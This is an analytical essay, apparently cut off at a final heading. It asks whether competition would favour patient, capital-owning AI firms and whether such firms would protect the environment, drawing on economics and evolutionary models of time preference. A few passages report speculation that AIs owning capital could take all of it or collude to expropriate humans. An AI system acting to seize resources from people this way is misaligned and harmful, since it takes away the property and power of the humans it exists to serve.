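# Whether competition selects for patient AI agents, and whether patient agents would protect the environment

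## The argument from competition to conservation

Pure time preference is the yearly rate at which a person or organisation discounts a benefit merely because it comes later. Economists call an agent patient when that rate is low, and they have long suspected that patience is related to wealth. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae attributed the different fortunes of nations partly to the "effective desire of accumulation", a psychological trait that he thought varied between countries and determined how much each one saved and invested. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) begins its history of the subject with Rae.

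The same argument is now made about AI. Suppose that AI systems come to make most or all of the decisions in some companies, and that these companies can own assets and reinvest their earnings. Such a firm could in principle last for centuries. If owners who discount the future only slightly end up with most of the wealth, much of the world may eventually belong to firms that give real weight to what happens in five hundred years. On this argument, they would look after the Earth because they would expect to still exist when any damage to it affected them.

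Taken step by step, the hope rests on four premises:

1. AI firms will differ in how much they discount the future.
2. Under competition, the more patient firms will gain a growing share of resources.
3. Patient owners avoid destroying things of lasting value.
4. The Earth's living environment has lasting value to those owners.

If all four hold, the owners who come to control most resources will largely spare the environment.

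The argument is a composite, and neither Robin Hanson nor James Lovelock makes all of it. Hanson, an economist, argues in *Long Views Are Coming* for something close to premise 2. He says that competition, if it goes on long enough, will favour units that care about the distant future and can plan for it. He thinks this would end the neglect of the future, but he doesn't claim that the winners would conserve forests or rivers, and he allows that they may fight over which direction the future should take. Lovelock originated the Gaia hypothesis that life helps to regulate the planet. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from his book *Novacene*, he wrote that machine intelligences would at first need organic life to keep the Earth cool. This is a version of premise 4, but it doesn't rest on an argument about patience.

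This section gives the evidence for premise 1, and later sections test the other three. Selection might favour appetite for growth, good forecasting or haste over patience. A patient owner might do better by selling a forest than by keeping it. An AI firm might have reason to keep only a few parts of nature.

Selection may also be too slow to prevent irreversible damage, and none of the four premises covers this. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives the general rule for selection among types of AI: the logarithm of the ratio between two populations changes at a rate equal to the difference in their expected log growth rates. Patience therefore helps only so far as it raises growth. Under this rule, if two firms start at equal size and one grows at 3% a year and the other at 2%, the faster firm holds 73% of their joint wealth after a century and 99% after five centuries.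 Throughout the first century, the slower firm still controls more than a quarter, enough to drain a wetland that no later owner can restore. In the paper's simulations, the median time to get near the favoured type ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones. The trait in those simulations was not patience, so the figures are little guide to how fast patience would spread, but they do illustrate that selection with a clear direction can still be slow.

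### Discount rate, discount factor and interest rate

The discount rate, written ρ, is the measure of pure time preference. From it comes the discount factor, β = 1/(1+ρ), which is the weight on a benefit one year away relative to the same benefit now. The weights compound, so a benefit t years away has weight β to the power t, and an amount B that arrives then has the present value

PV = B / (1+ρ)^t.

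Small differences in ρ turn into enormous ones over a century:

| Discount rate ρ | Discount factor β | One unit in 100 years | One unit in 500 years | One unit every year for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | 0.0076 | less than a billionth | 20 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.37 | 0.0069 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1,000 |

An owner who discounts at 5% would give up less than a hundredth of a unit today for one unit a century from now. At 0.1%, the same owner would give up nine tenths. The last column, 1/ρ, fits a river or a forest better because these yield something every year. A river is worth twenty years' yield to an owner who discounts at 5% and a thousand years' yield to one who discounts at 0.1%. Premise 3 is plausible mostly because of this arithmetic.

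Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937, though he thought it arbitrary to assume that people behave this way. According to Frederick and colleagues, it became widely used because it was simple and looked like compound interest, and later research contradicted nearly every assumption behind it in at least some situations. For an AI firm, it is a convenient idealisation.

The interest rate, r, can be used in the same formula, but it measures the return an owner can earn by investing elsewhere, which depends on technology and markets, not only on that owner's patience. Suppose a firm with ρ of 0.1% owns a stand of trees that will be worth one unit in a hundred years and nothing before then. Discounting at ρ, the firm values the trees at 0.90 today. A logger offers 0.10, which would grow to about 13 units over the same century if invested at an interest rate of 5%. Those 13 units are the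 opportunity cost of keeping the trees. A patient firm has more reason to sell, because it gives those distant units nearly full weight. Much depends on whether r would stay at 5% in an economy full of patient savers.

### What patience is not

Several other traits produce behaviour that looks like patience, and arguments about long-lived AI firms slide between them easily.

The length of an agent's horizon is separate from its discount rate. A firm that will close in ten years may weigh each of those years equally, which gives it a short horizon and a discount rate of zero. Horizon alone can change conduct a great deal. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson gives the example of someone who cares only about the next 24 hours and so has no need to work or even to eat, while someone who cares about the next decade must do both. A long life doesn't guarantee a low discount rate either. Hanson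 remarks in *Long Views Are Coming* that even immortals can put the short run first.

Planning ability is also separate from concern for the future. A founder may care deeply about the year 2200 and leave behind a plan that fails by 2040. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates the distinction. A small language model was given investment problems with a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some of the problems the deadline was one to five years away, so only the six-month option could pay out in time. The model still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and closer analysis showed that its choices followed the position of the options in the prompt. Merely counting choices of the later reward would therefore have suggested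 a patience the model did not have.

Saving depends on both patience and satiation, the fall in the value of further wealth as an agent grows richer. If two equally rich owners have the same ρ, but one will soon have all the houses and paintings it could want while the other wants to explore the universe, the explorer will save more. The economist Phil Trammell made this point in a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Because satiation also affects saving, a high saving rate is poor evidence of a low discount rate.

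*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a single rule for when to collect a reward in economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning. The rule is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to collect it when the two rates are equal. An impatient owner who discounts at 5% will therefore keep a stock that grows at 8%, and a patient owner who discounts at 1% will cash in one that grows at 0.5%. The effect of patience is clearer when the reward's growth rate declines over time. If a reward gains the same amount every year, the best time to collect it is after 1/ρ years, where ρ is the discount rate. That is 20 years at 5% and 100 years at 1%.

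An agent may also discount the future for reasons other than impatience. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" for the narrower preference for having utility sooner. Rae observed that sailors and soldiers spent freely because they might not live to enjoy their savings, and that people who moved from unhealthy climates to healthy ones became thrifty. An AI firm faces a similar replacement risk, written h, which is the yearly chance that someone shuts it down, supersedes it or expropriates it before it collects on an investment. With ρ at 0.1% and h at 5%, a firm that values only the returns it survives to collect will decide much as if it discounted at 5.4%. People's patience is hard to measure for a similar reason. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review of the experimental literature, attributes choices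 between money now and money later partly to factors other than underlying time preference.

### Two reasons to keep a river

Two firms could each protect a stretch of river they own, but for different reasons. The first runs a data centre and needs cold water. It practises instrumental conservation, which means keeping a part of nature because that part serves some other goal. The second values the river for its own sake and wants it to continue existing whether or not it is useful. For years, nobody could tell the two firms apart by watching them. If a cheaper coolant then came on the market, the first firm would have no further reason to keep the river. Even before that, it would have reason to protect only the water's temperature and flow, not the trout.

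Lovelock's argument is instrumental and applies only for a limited time. His machines need the organic world "initially at least", but according to Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, he expected AI to later reshape the planet in ways that suit synthetic life.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) includes both kinds of reason in one formal model. In one game, a language model and a scripted partner draw on a common-pool resource, a stock that several agents can use and none can keep the others from using. In some versions, each unit of effort earns more when the stock is larger, which gives players an instrumental reason to hold back. The game also has an environmental score that both players can see but that never adds to their earnings. The model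 has separate parameters for how much weight a player puts on that score, how much it discounts later rounds, and how often it looks only one step ahead.

The last round of such a game separates the two reasons. A player that doesn't discount the future but cares only about its own earnings gains nothing by leaving any of the stock behind, while a player that gives the environmental score some weight does gain. So patience strengthens whatever reason an owner already has to keep something, but it can't supply the reason. The patient owner in the table above multiplies the value of next century's river by 0.90, and if that value is zero, the product is zero too. Premise 4 therefore needs its own supporting argument.

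### Why AI firms might differ from human owners

Rich people have always been able to save, and some have been patient, yet no dynasty of savers owns the world. Hanson, in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, mentions two obstacles: individuals die, and they have trouble controlling whoever spends their money afterwards. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell adds two familiar outcomes, that the children squander the fortune or a foundation gives it away. An AI firm has no fixed lifespan, so it could avoid the handover. But it could still be replaced, and new AI models now supersede old ones so quickly that this risk is not small.

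Competition can also select for patience only if firms pass it on, because otherwise differences between firms would fade before competition could act on them. AI firms may be able to pass on their traits by copying. Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes companies that can duplicate a skilled worker, a proven team or an entire organisation, which human firms cannot do because they consist of people, though he was only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right. A firm that can copy its staff exactly can presumably copy its goals, including its discount rate, so copying would preserve impatience as faithfully as patience.

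Designers can build in differences in patience. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that in reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward, the discount factor is mostly a setting that engineers choose for computational convenience. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI bargaining in supply chains, sets each negotiator's discount factor in its prompt and distinguishes it from the cost of delay to the human or company the negotiator acts for. The two can differ, so an AI firm might be more or less patient than its owners.

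Current language models support premise 1 only weakly. Their choices differ, but many seem to have no stable discount rate for a firm to inherit. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human controls, but when they had the models reason step by step, a smaller model favoured the present more and a larger one became oddly patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers did not trade off delay against reward in the regular way that discounting implies.

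The remaining difference is reinvestment. Human owners live off their capital, while an AI firm with no living expenses could reinvest all its returns. At a return of 5%, full reinvestment multiplies a fortune about 131 times in a century. If the owners spend three percentage points of that return each year, the multiple drops to about 7. An AI firm whose human shareholders insist on a dividend of that size would grow at the same slower rate, however patient its software is.

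## How patient savers come to own most of the capital

In a 1928 paper about saving, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey guessed that if some people discount the future less than others, society will divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Premise 2 of the conservation argument derives from this remark, with AI firms in place of thrifty households. Economists have since proved his guess under some assumptions and found counterexamples under others.

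### From conjecture to proof

Mitra and Sorger note in *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013) that Ramsey's reasoning covered only an economy that stays the same from year to year. Becker gave the first proof for that case half a century after Ramsey, in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In his model, households differ in patience and can save but not borrow. They work for firms and rent them capital, meaning machines, buildings and other durable things used in production. The economy has exactly one steady state, in which every household's capital and consumption stay constant. In it, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on wages alone. At about the same time, Truman Bewley proved that if households can borrow, and so spend the wages of later decades in advance, all but the most patient consume nothing after a finite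 time.

An economy that starts away from its steady state might never reach it. Mitra and Sorger proved that it does in a model that uses continuous time, as Ramsey did. The model has a fixed number of households that live for ever and foresee all future wages and returns, and one of them is strictly more patient than the rest. Whoever owns the capital at the start, the most patient household owns all of it after some date, though the theorem puts no limit on how late that date may be. Capital, wages and consumption then converge to Becker's steady state.

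### Why the interest rate falls until one saver is left

Consider a household that spends the same amount every year and wonders whether to move one unit of spending from this year to the next. If it saves the unit, it will have 1+r units next year, and it weights each of them by β. It gains by saving only if β(1+r) is greater than 1, which is the same as r being greater than its discount rate ρ. When β(1+r) is below 1, it gains by spending some of its capital now. The general rule is

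u′(c this year) = β(1+r) × u′(c next year),

where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes c. That value falls as consumption rises. So if β(1+r) is above 1, the household plans to consume more next year than this year.

A patient household with a β of 0.99 holds its capital constant at an interest rate of about 1.0%, and an impatient one with a β of 0.95 does so at about 5.3%. At 8%, both accumulate capital. Because the number of workers is fixed, each additional machine produces less than the last, so the interest rate r falls as capital grows. Once r drops below 5.3%, the impatient household starts to spend its capital while the patient one keeps accumulating. At 3%, for example, β(1+r) is 0.98 for the impatient household and 1.02 for the patient one. The decline stops at 1.0%, where the patient household no longer gains by adding to its capital,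 and by then the impatient household has none left. According to Hayashi (2020), only the most patient household can "survive", regardless of earnings and the initial distribution of capital.

The patient household's saving lowers the return on capital to a level that only it will accept, so it can come to own most of the capital without being cleverer or luckier than the others.

A household that owns all the capital can still have a small income. Suppose that capital always earns a third of output before depreciation, and that 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. An economy whose most patient household has β of 0.99 then ends up with 2.2 times as much capital as one in which everybody has β of 0.95, and its wages are about 31% higher. Yet the patient household, which owns all of that capital, receives only about 8% of the economy's income after depreciation, because the return is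 only 1% a year. The patient household therefore has nearly all the influence if influence comes from deciding what happens to assets, but workers have far more if it comes from spending power.

### A worked example with a fixed return

The arithmetic changes if r never falls. Suppose that two agents live only off their wealth, earn the same fixed return, and have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their consumption adds the same satisfaction whether they are rich or poor. The best plan for each is then to spend a fraction 1−β of its wealth every period and keep the fraction β, whatever the return. Wealth W grows by the rule

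W next period = β(1+r) × W this period.

The return cancels when we divide the patient agent's wealth by the impatient agent's. With β of 0.99 and 0.95, this ratio grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, each period, and by a factor of about 62 over 100 periods. If the patient agent starts with 1% of the total wealth, the ratio goes from 1:99 to about 62:99, which gives it a 38% share. After 200 periods it has about 97%.

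| Periods | Patient agent's share against a rival with β of 0.95 | Patient agent's share against a rival with β of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 38% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 97% | 7.1% |
| 500 | over 99.99% | 62% |

The second column of shares shows that a patient saver can take centuries to overtake a slightly less patient rival. A rival that discounts at about 2% instead of 1% still holds most of the wealth after 450 years.

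In this example, unlike in Ramsey's economy, the impatient agent needn't get poorer as its share of wealth falls. At a return of 10%, its wealth grows by 4.5% a period and is 82 times as large after a century, while its share falls from 99% to 62%, so it might never notice the decline. The patient agent's advantage can also disappear if it earns a lower return. If it earns 5%, it gains no ground on an impatient agent that earns 9.4%.

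### Where the result fails

Mitra and Sorger's theorem depends on time being continuous. When households make decisions at separate dates, such as once a year, the interest rate can keep rising and falling forever instead of settling. Every household but the most patient must still run out of capital again and again, but it may rebuild its holdings in between. In an example by Michael Stern, which Becker (2006) reports in *Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents*, the impatient households never lose their capital permanently. In *On Ramsey Equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) construct an economy in which even the most patient household repeatedly loses all its capital. They call this a "strong refutation" of the idea that it must end up owning everything.

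In discrete time too, the most patient household ends up with all the capital if capital's total income always rises as the stock grows, and Becker and colleagues proved the result under a weaker condition. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* reviews other ways to restore convergence, such as having firms pay wages in advance. The counterexamples can therefore arise only where extra capital at some point reduces capital's total income, as it might if machines were nearly useless without workers. This would not happen if machines could easily replace workers, so Stern's example is a weak reason to doubt that patient AI firms would come out ahead.

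A bigger problem is that patience may not last. Suppose that two firms each keep 99% of their wealth in some periods and 95% in others, at random and equally often. Both then grow as if they always kept about 97%. After 100 periods, one is typically about 1.3 times as wealthy as the other, compared with 62 times if one had always kept 99% and the other 95%. An AI firm whose discount rate changed with every new model it adopted would be in the same position as these two firms.

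Human dynasties face a similar problem when heirs spend what earlier generations saved. Over a 33-year generation, the patient agent in the worked example becomes about four times as rich relative to its rival, so an heir who spends three quarters of the fortune erases that gain. An annual wealth tax of 4% on the patient agent alone would also cancel its advantage, as would war losses that fell mainly on the largest fortunes. Taxing both agents at the same rate would not affect their shares.

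New arrivals can also keep ownership spread out. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model a growing population in which each newcomer lives for ever but starts with nothing. Depending on the economy, either the most patient agents own everything or less patient ones hold some capital too. Because newcomers bring no capital, capital per head can hold steady only if existing owners keep adding to theirs. They will do so only if the interest rate is above their discount rate, and the interest rate may then be high enough for less patient agents to save as well. Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from concentrated to shared ownership. The last two presumably raise the return enough to give others a reason to save, even though they appear to favour the rich.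 A steady supply of newly founded AI firms might have a similar effect, provided that the founders did not fund them with an existing owner's capital.

Concentrated wealth is poor evidence of patience, so if a few AI firms came to own most of the world, we couldn't infer their discount rates from that. In the yard-sale model of an economy, identical agents meet in pairs and make trades that are fair on average. Börgers and Greengard (2024), in *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases*, point out that one agent almost surely ends up with everything, by luck alone. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, describe a model that relies less on luck, in which wealthy people have more reason to look for high returns because the effort earns more on a larger sum. In the long run, a small minority holds a large amount of capital and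 manages it full-time, while most people work and hold none.

### What full automation would change

In Ramsey's economy, returns fall as capital accumulates because there are too few workers to use it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that this shortage has also limited inequality through most of modern history. When the rich accumulate capital, they lower the interest rate and raise wages. The essay compares them to owners of desert oases, who can dig so many new wells that their combined income from selling water falls. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They therefore reject the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that capital accumulation was already making inequality grow without limit.

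They think he may be right about the future. Under what they call full automation, machines can make every good or a close substitute for it, and there are plenty of machines. Robots can then build and run more robots, so returns need not fall as the stock grows. Trammell gives the simplest formula in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026):

K next period − K = sAK − δK.

Here K is the number of robots, A is the number of new robots each can build in a period if it does nothing else, s is the fraction of their time they spend building, and δ is the fraction of robots that wear out each period. If A is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, the return, r, is 30%, whether there are a thousand robots or a trillion. Because the return is fixed in this worked example, patience changes savers' shares of the capital without changing r.

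Trammell and Patel add that automation would remove a source of new fortunes. Much of today's growth comes from small firms that take market share from large ones, and much of the gain goes to founders and early employees who were not rich before. If an AI system did the founder's job, the gain would go to the system's owners, and so to existing capital. A family that squandered its money could also no longer earn it back through work. Owners of capital would therefore have strong reasons to develop better ways of binding heirs and trustees, and Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may be much easier to commit to a policy than people are.

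According to the essay, the future owners would be those who start out richest, who are most patient or save as though they were, who take the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, and who can commit themselves and their successors to saving and investing this way. Starting wealth matters because large investors can get into private companies and other high-return investments that small savers can't, and as the worked example showed, a few percentage points of extra return can outweigh a large difference in patience. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale from 0 (equality) to 1 (one person gets everything). The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. So much of the concentration they predict would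 occur without any selection for patience.

American law already limits the patience of foundations by requiring them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel consider this minimum almost meaningless if interest rates rise to many times 5%, because a foundation could obey it and still grow very fast. That is true of the foundation's absolute wealth, but in the logarithmic example its wealth would still shrink by about 4% a year relative to that of a rival that kept 99% of its assets, however high the return. A minimum on everyone's spending, which the essay discusses as a possible policy, would remove much of the advantage of patience.

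### Would returns really stay high?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make machines much better substitutes for workers, but argues that this isn't enough for capital to grow without limit. Capital grows only while the return on the next machine exceeds depreciation plus the savers' rate of impatience. For growth to be unlimited, the return must stay above that sum however much capital there is. Rapid progress makes this harder because each new generation of machines makes the previous one obsolete, which raises depreciation. If depreciation is 30% and impatience is 3%, the return must always exceed 33%. Albrecht thinks capital is more likely to stop growing at a finite level, with its owners receiving perhaps 70% or 80% of all income but not 100%.

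This is a serious objection to the prediction that wages will shrink to a negligible share of income, but a much weaker one to the claim that patient savers will own the capital. If accumulation stops where the return after depreciation equals the savers' discount rate, and savers differ in patience, the economy again works as in Ramsey's model, and the most patient household still ends up holding all the capital. High depreciation mainly reduces how much patience adds to the total capital stock. In the earlier calculation, which assumed 5% depreciation, the patient economy had 2.2 times as much capital as the impatient one. With 30% depreciation, it has only 1.2 times as much.

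Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would fall on workers. Savers would accumulate less until their after-tax return rose back to the level they require, and wages would be lower because there would be less capital per worker. By the same reasoning, the most patient saver would still come to own most of the capital under a flat tax on capital income. In a note of January 2026, Trammell and Patel concede that ownership would also become completely concentrated in the limit under a flat consumption tax that the government pays back in equal amounts. They conclude that larger fortunes must face proportionally larger tax bills.

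Other critics pointed out that people may always want some things from other people, such as live concerts. In the Forethought essay, Trammell first grants that this could matter a great deal. He imagines a consumer who can get at most ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human performances. As machines multiply, the consumer eventually values another doubling of their output less than one more ticket, and most spending goes to the performers. The return on capital would then depend on whether it was measured in robots or in tickets. An owner whose stock of robots doubled could buy fewer tickets than before if each robot now bought less than half as many.

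Trammell nonetheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. He argues that natural beaches and many other things not made by hand will stay scarce too, that a concert takes time away from entertainment that may be far better, and that some wants, such as philanthropy, are hard to exhaust. In the conversation with Patel, he compares the concert argument to a forecast a medieval Mongolian might have made, that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy. He allows that the outcome could go either way, and the analogy doesn't show whether new goods will keep appearing fast enough to hold returns up.

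### Who would be allowed to keep the capital?

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme concentration follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he thinks some of those premises are absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will remain the main owners of capital, and that courts or governments will respect human claims even to galaxies. Mowshowitz argues that if the law lets AIs own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to the systems that pursue them. AIs might also agree to expropriate humans while respecting one another's property.

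The first part of this criticism doesn't affect the conservation argument, which already assumes that AI firms can own and reinvest assets. The doubts about property do weaken it. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody confiscates a firm's assets, the firm has about a 13% chance of keeping them for 200 years, the time the patient agent needed to reach a 97% share in the worked example. The risk may also grow as the firm gets richer, since a firm that owns a third of the world's capital is a more tempting target than one that owns a hundredth.

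The partial answer in Trammell and Patel's essay is that people who are no longer needed for production might still have political power if they could do enough damage, so a government that protects human interests could survive full automation. Mowshowitz replies that humans' share of the capacity for violence would also fall to zero. Neither side models how secure property would be among AI owners of very different sizes, which is what a patient firm would most need to know.

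### Two paths for the interest rate

If returns fall as capital grows, the most patient owners end up with all the capital, and r falls to their discount rate, 1% in the example. If returns stay high, patient owners still gain a growing share, but r remains at 10% or 30% however patient they are. The difference matters for forests and fish because r sets the opportunity cost of leaving them alone.

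Returns to capital could also stay high at first and fall later. Natural resources now receive about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel presume that this share would rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, because land and materials would then limit production. An extra robot would add little at that point, so returns would fall. They think this is probably a long way off. If so, patient owners would build up much of their lead while returns were high, and the interest rate would fall to the low level of Ramsey's economy only once the factories had covered most of the land.

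## What natural selection does to time preference

In Ramsey's model, each household has a fixed discount rate, with no explanation of why one might discount at 1% and another at 5%. In living things, natural selection may be part of the explanation. Several researchers have tried to calculate the discount rate it would produce in humans, and their reasoning also suggests what to expect of agents that reproduce by copying.

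### Half a parent's genes

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined a mother who can either use a resource now or invest it for her daughter. The investment pays out one generation later, when the daughter is as old as her mother is now. Rogers chose these ages so that most of the biological differences between the two women would cancel out. Women of the same age can expect the same number of future children, so a given benefit does as much for the daughter's reproduction then as for the mother's now.

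Kinship does not cancel out. If the mother carries a rare gene that inclines her to save, her daughter has a one-in-two chance of carrying it too. An investment that merely returned what the mother put in would cost the gene half its stake on average, so the gene breaks even only if the return is twofold. In a growing population the return must be larger still, because one more survivor makes up a smaller share of the total. If i is the interest rate, T the length of a generation in years and p the rate of population growth, the break-even condition is

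e^(iT) = 2 × e^(pT), or i = (ln 2)/T + p.

The left side of the first equation is what one unit grows to in T years with continuous compounding. The human population barely grew during most of prehistory, so Rogers set p at zero. For T he used 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, which gives 0.693/28.9, or 2.4% a year. He considered this reasonably close to long-term interest rates.

Ageing adds to impatience over shorter periods. Rogers estimates that a woman of 20 should value a benefit she will receive at 40 about half as much as the same benefit now, because by then she will have few fertile years left. This is a discount rate of 3.2% a year, and over the next five years alone the rate is 5.9%. A reader who commented on Hanson's *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* argued that ageing explains most discounting, since people who stayed young would have little reason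 to favour their children over their own future selves. Software doesn't age in this way, though it does become obsolete.

In a comment on Rogers's paper, Robson and Szentes (2008) supported the biological approach but rejected the 2% prediction. A mother of 20 can save for her newborn daughter for 20 years, and a mother of 30 for 30 years. Each breaks even if her money doubles, which takes an interest rate of about 3.5% over 20 years and about 2.3% over 30, so no single rate is the break-even rate for both.

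They also found a fault in how Rogers measured the value of a descendant. Rogers counted all children alike, but a child who inherits more is more likely to survive and have children. Robson and Szentes showed, in a small example in which nobody lives past three, that Rogers's measure leads parents to save too little. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) argued in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* that sexual reproduction may make a species more patient. A parent who shares only half its genes with each child spends less on the child and more on its own survival. The parent is then more likely to be alive later, so it has more reason to care about later years.

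### Growth and death

A simpler rule holds despite this criticism. Robson and Samuelson (2008) show in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* that when individuals face separate risks, selection favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the mortality rate.

In an asexual population that doubles every year, growth alone makes an offspring born a year from now count half as much as one born today. This corresponds to a discount factor of 0.5 and a discount rate of 100%. Suppose one organism has an offspring now and another has one a year from now. Ten years from now, the first offspring's line will have about 1,000 members and the second's about 500, and the second line will remain half as large. The second organism would need two offspring to make up for the delay. If adults also have a 10% chance of dying each year, an organism that waits may die before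 it breeds, so the delayed offspring counts only 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, as much.

Robson and colleagues derive the same rule from an organism that divides a fixed amount of food, I, between two breeding seasons. Let u(x) be the number of offspring that it produces with x units of food, s its chance of living to the second season, and λ the factor by which the population grows between seasons. The gene that spreads fastest is the one whose carriers choose x to maximise

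u(x) + (s/λ) × u(I − x).

Economists call this discounted utility, with s/λ as the discount factor. Lineages that happen to behave as if they did this calculation will outgrow the rest, so no organism needs to do it.

If the death rate rises equally at every age, population growth slows by exactly as much as the mortality term increases, so the sum of the two stays the same. A replacement risk that hit old and new AI firms equally might therefore leave the discount rate that selection favours unchanged, even though it would make any single firm less likely to collect on its investments.

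For humans, the rule seems to predict too little impatience. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that hunter-gatherers die at a rate of 1% a year at age ten and 4% at sixty, and that population growth over our evolutionary history was about zero. Yet some studies of living people find discount rates of 12% to 20%. Robson and Samuelson propose that the gap arose because droughts, epidemics and failed harvests struck everyone at once. If a population grows at 3% a year for 50 years and then a famine kills 77% of people of every age, its long-run growth is zero. But the famine kills the same fraction of the families who had children early as of those who waited, so each year of delay in the good times still leaves the late starters another 3% behind.

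In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins (2013) compares this pattern to the teeth of a saw and points out that discounting depends on growth during the good times. If AI firms boomed for decades between crises that shut down most of them at random, discounting would likewise depend on growth during the boom years.

### Patient about spending, in a hurry to grow

In Ramsey's economy and its variants, the winners discount at close to zero, while in the doubling population, selection favours organisms that discount at 100%. These results are compatible because the rates apply to different things. An investor's ρ discounts consumption, and whatever the investor consumes stops growing. The organism's rate discounts offspring, which produce more offspring and so are closer to reinvested capital than to consumption.

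In an economy where robots double their number every year, an AI firm with a ρ of zero would take one robot today over 1.9 robots next year, because the one robot would have become two by then. Anyone who inferred the firm's time preference from this choice would conclude that it discounts at 90% or more. But the firm wants the robot early only so that it can reinvest. It is patient about consumption, and would give up a luxury today for a slightly greater one in the year 2300.

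In 1997, subscribers to a mailing list compared Hanson's patient agents to the calm immortals of science fiction. Hanson (1997) replied in *Re: Evolved Preferences* that those immortals lacked the growth rate these models predict, which is "as fast as possible". He thought that grey goo, the hypothetical swarm of self-copying machines, was a closer match. In another message, he added that interest rates should track growth rates. An owner who is patient in this sense would sell a slow-growing forest to invest in something faster, so it does not much resemble the caretaker that the conservation argument needs.

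### Agents that can copy themselves

Hanson began the discussion in *Evolved Preferences* (1997) by asking what would happen once agents no longer needed sex to exchange information. The ln 2 in Rogers's equation comes from the one-half chance that a child carries a given gene of its parent. If parent and offspring are identical, that chance is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the term disappears, as Rogers noted, and only population growth is left. Hanson concluded that "the longer time-horizon of asexual reproduction" should win out, and he expected that very patient agents that avoid risk and reason well would eventually dominate.

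But bacteria have always been able to copy themselves, and they have not displaced animals that reproduce sexually. In another message, *Re: Evolved Preferences*, Peter McCluskey (1997) objected that sex persists because it produces better-adapted offspring, and that he saw no sign of this changing. Hanson answered that two things had changed. Until recently, organisms made few long-term investments other than children, so a longer time horizon brought little benefit. They also had no good way to share improved designs except by mixing genes, whereas AIs might buy and sell designs for their components.

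Few copies would be perfect in practice, and Rogers's equation can be extended to cover this. Let q be the chance that a successor keeps the goals of the agent it replaces, and T the number of years between successors. The discount rate due to imperfect copying is then −(ln q)/T:

| Chance that a successor keeps the goals | A successor every 30 years | Every 5 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
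| 50% | 2.3% | 14% | 69% |
| 90% | 0.35% | 2.1% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top left figure is close to Rogers's estimate for humans. An AI firm that replaced its main model every year, with a 10% chance each time that its goals would change, would have far more reason to discount the future than a human parent does, because its savings might end up serving somebody else's goals. To match the human rate, each replacement would need a 98% chance of keeping the firm's goals. Hanson made a similar point about memes, the ideas and habits that spread from mind to mind. If a meme has only a 10% chance of surviving in a given future host, selection should make it more impatient than a gene.

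There are two further reasons to doubt that copying leads to patience. If Robson and colleagues are right that sex can increase patience, a switch to copying might reduce it. And McCluskey wondered whether an agent that already has a thousand copies would value the next one as much as a human parent values a second child. Each copy of a gene counts equally towards the gene's spread, but an AI needn't value its copies equally. An AI that wanted only to have some copy survive into the next millennium might stop at a thousand, and would then become less common relative to an AI that kept copying itself.

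### Why are returns still higher than growth?

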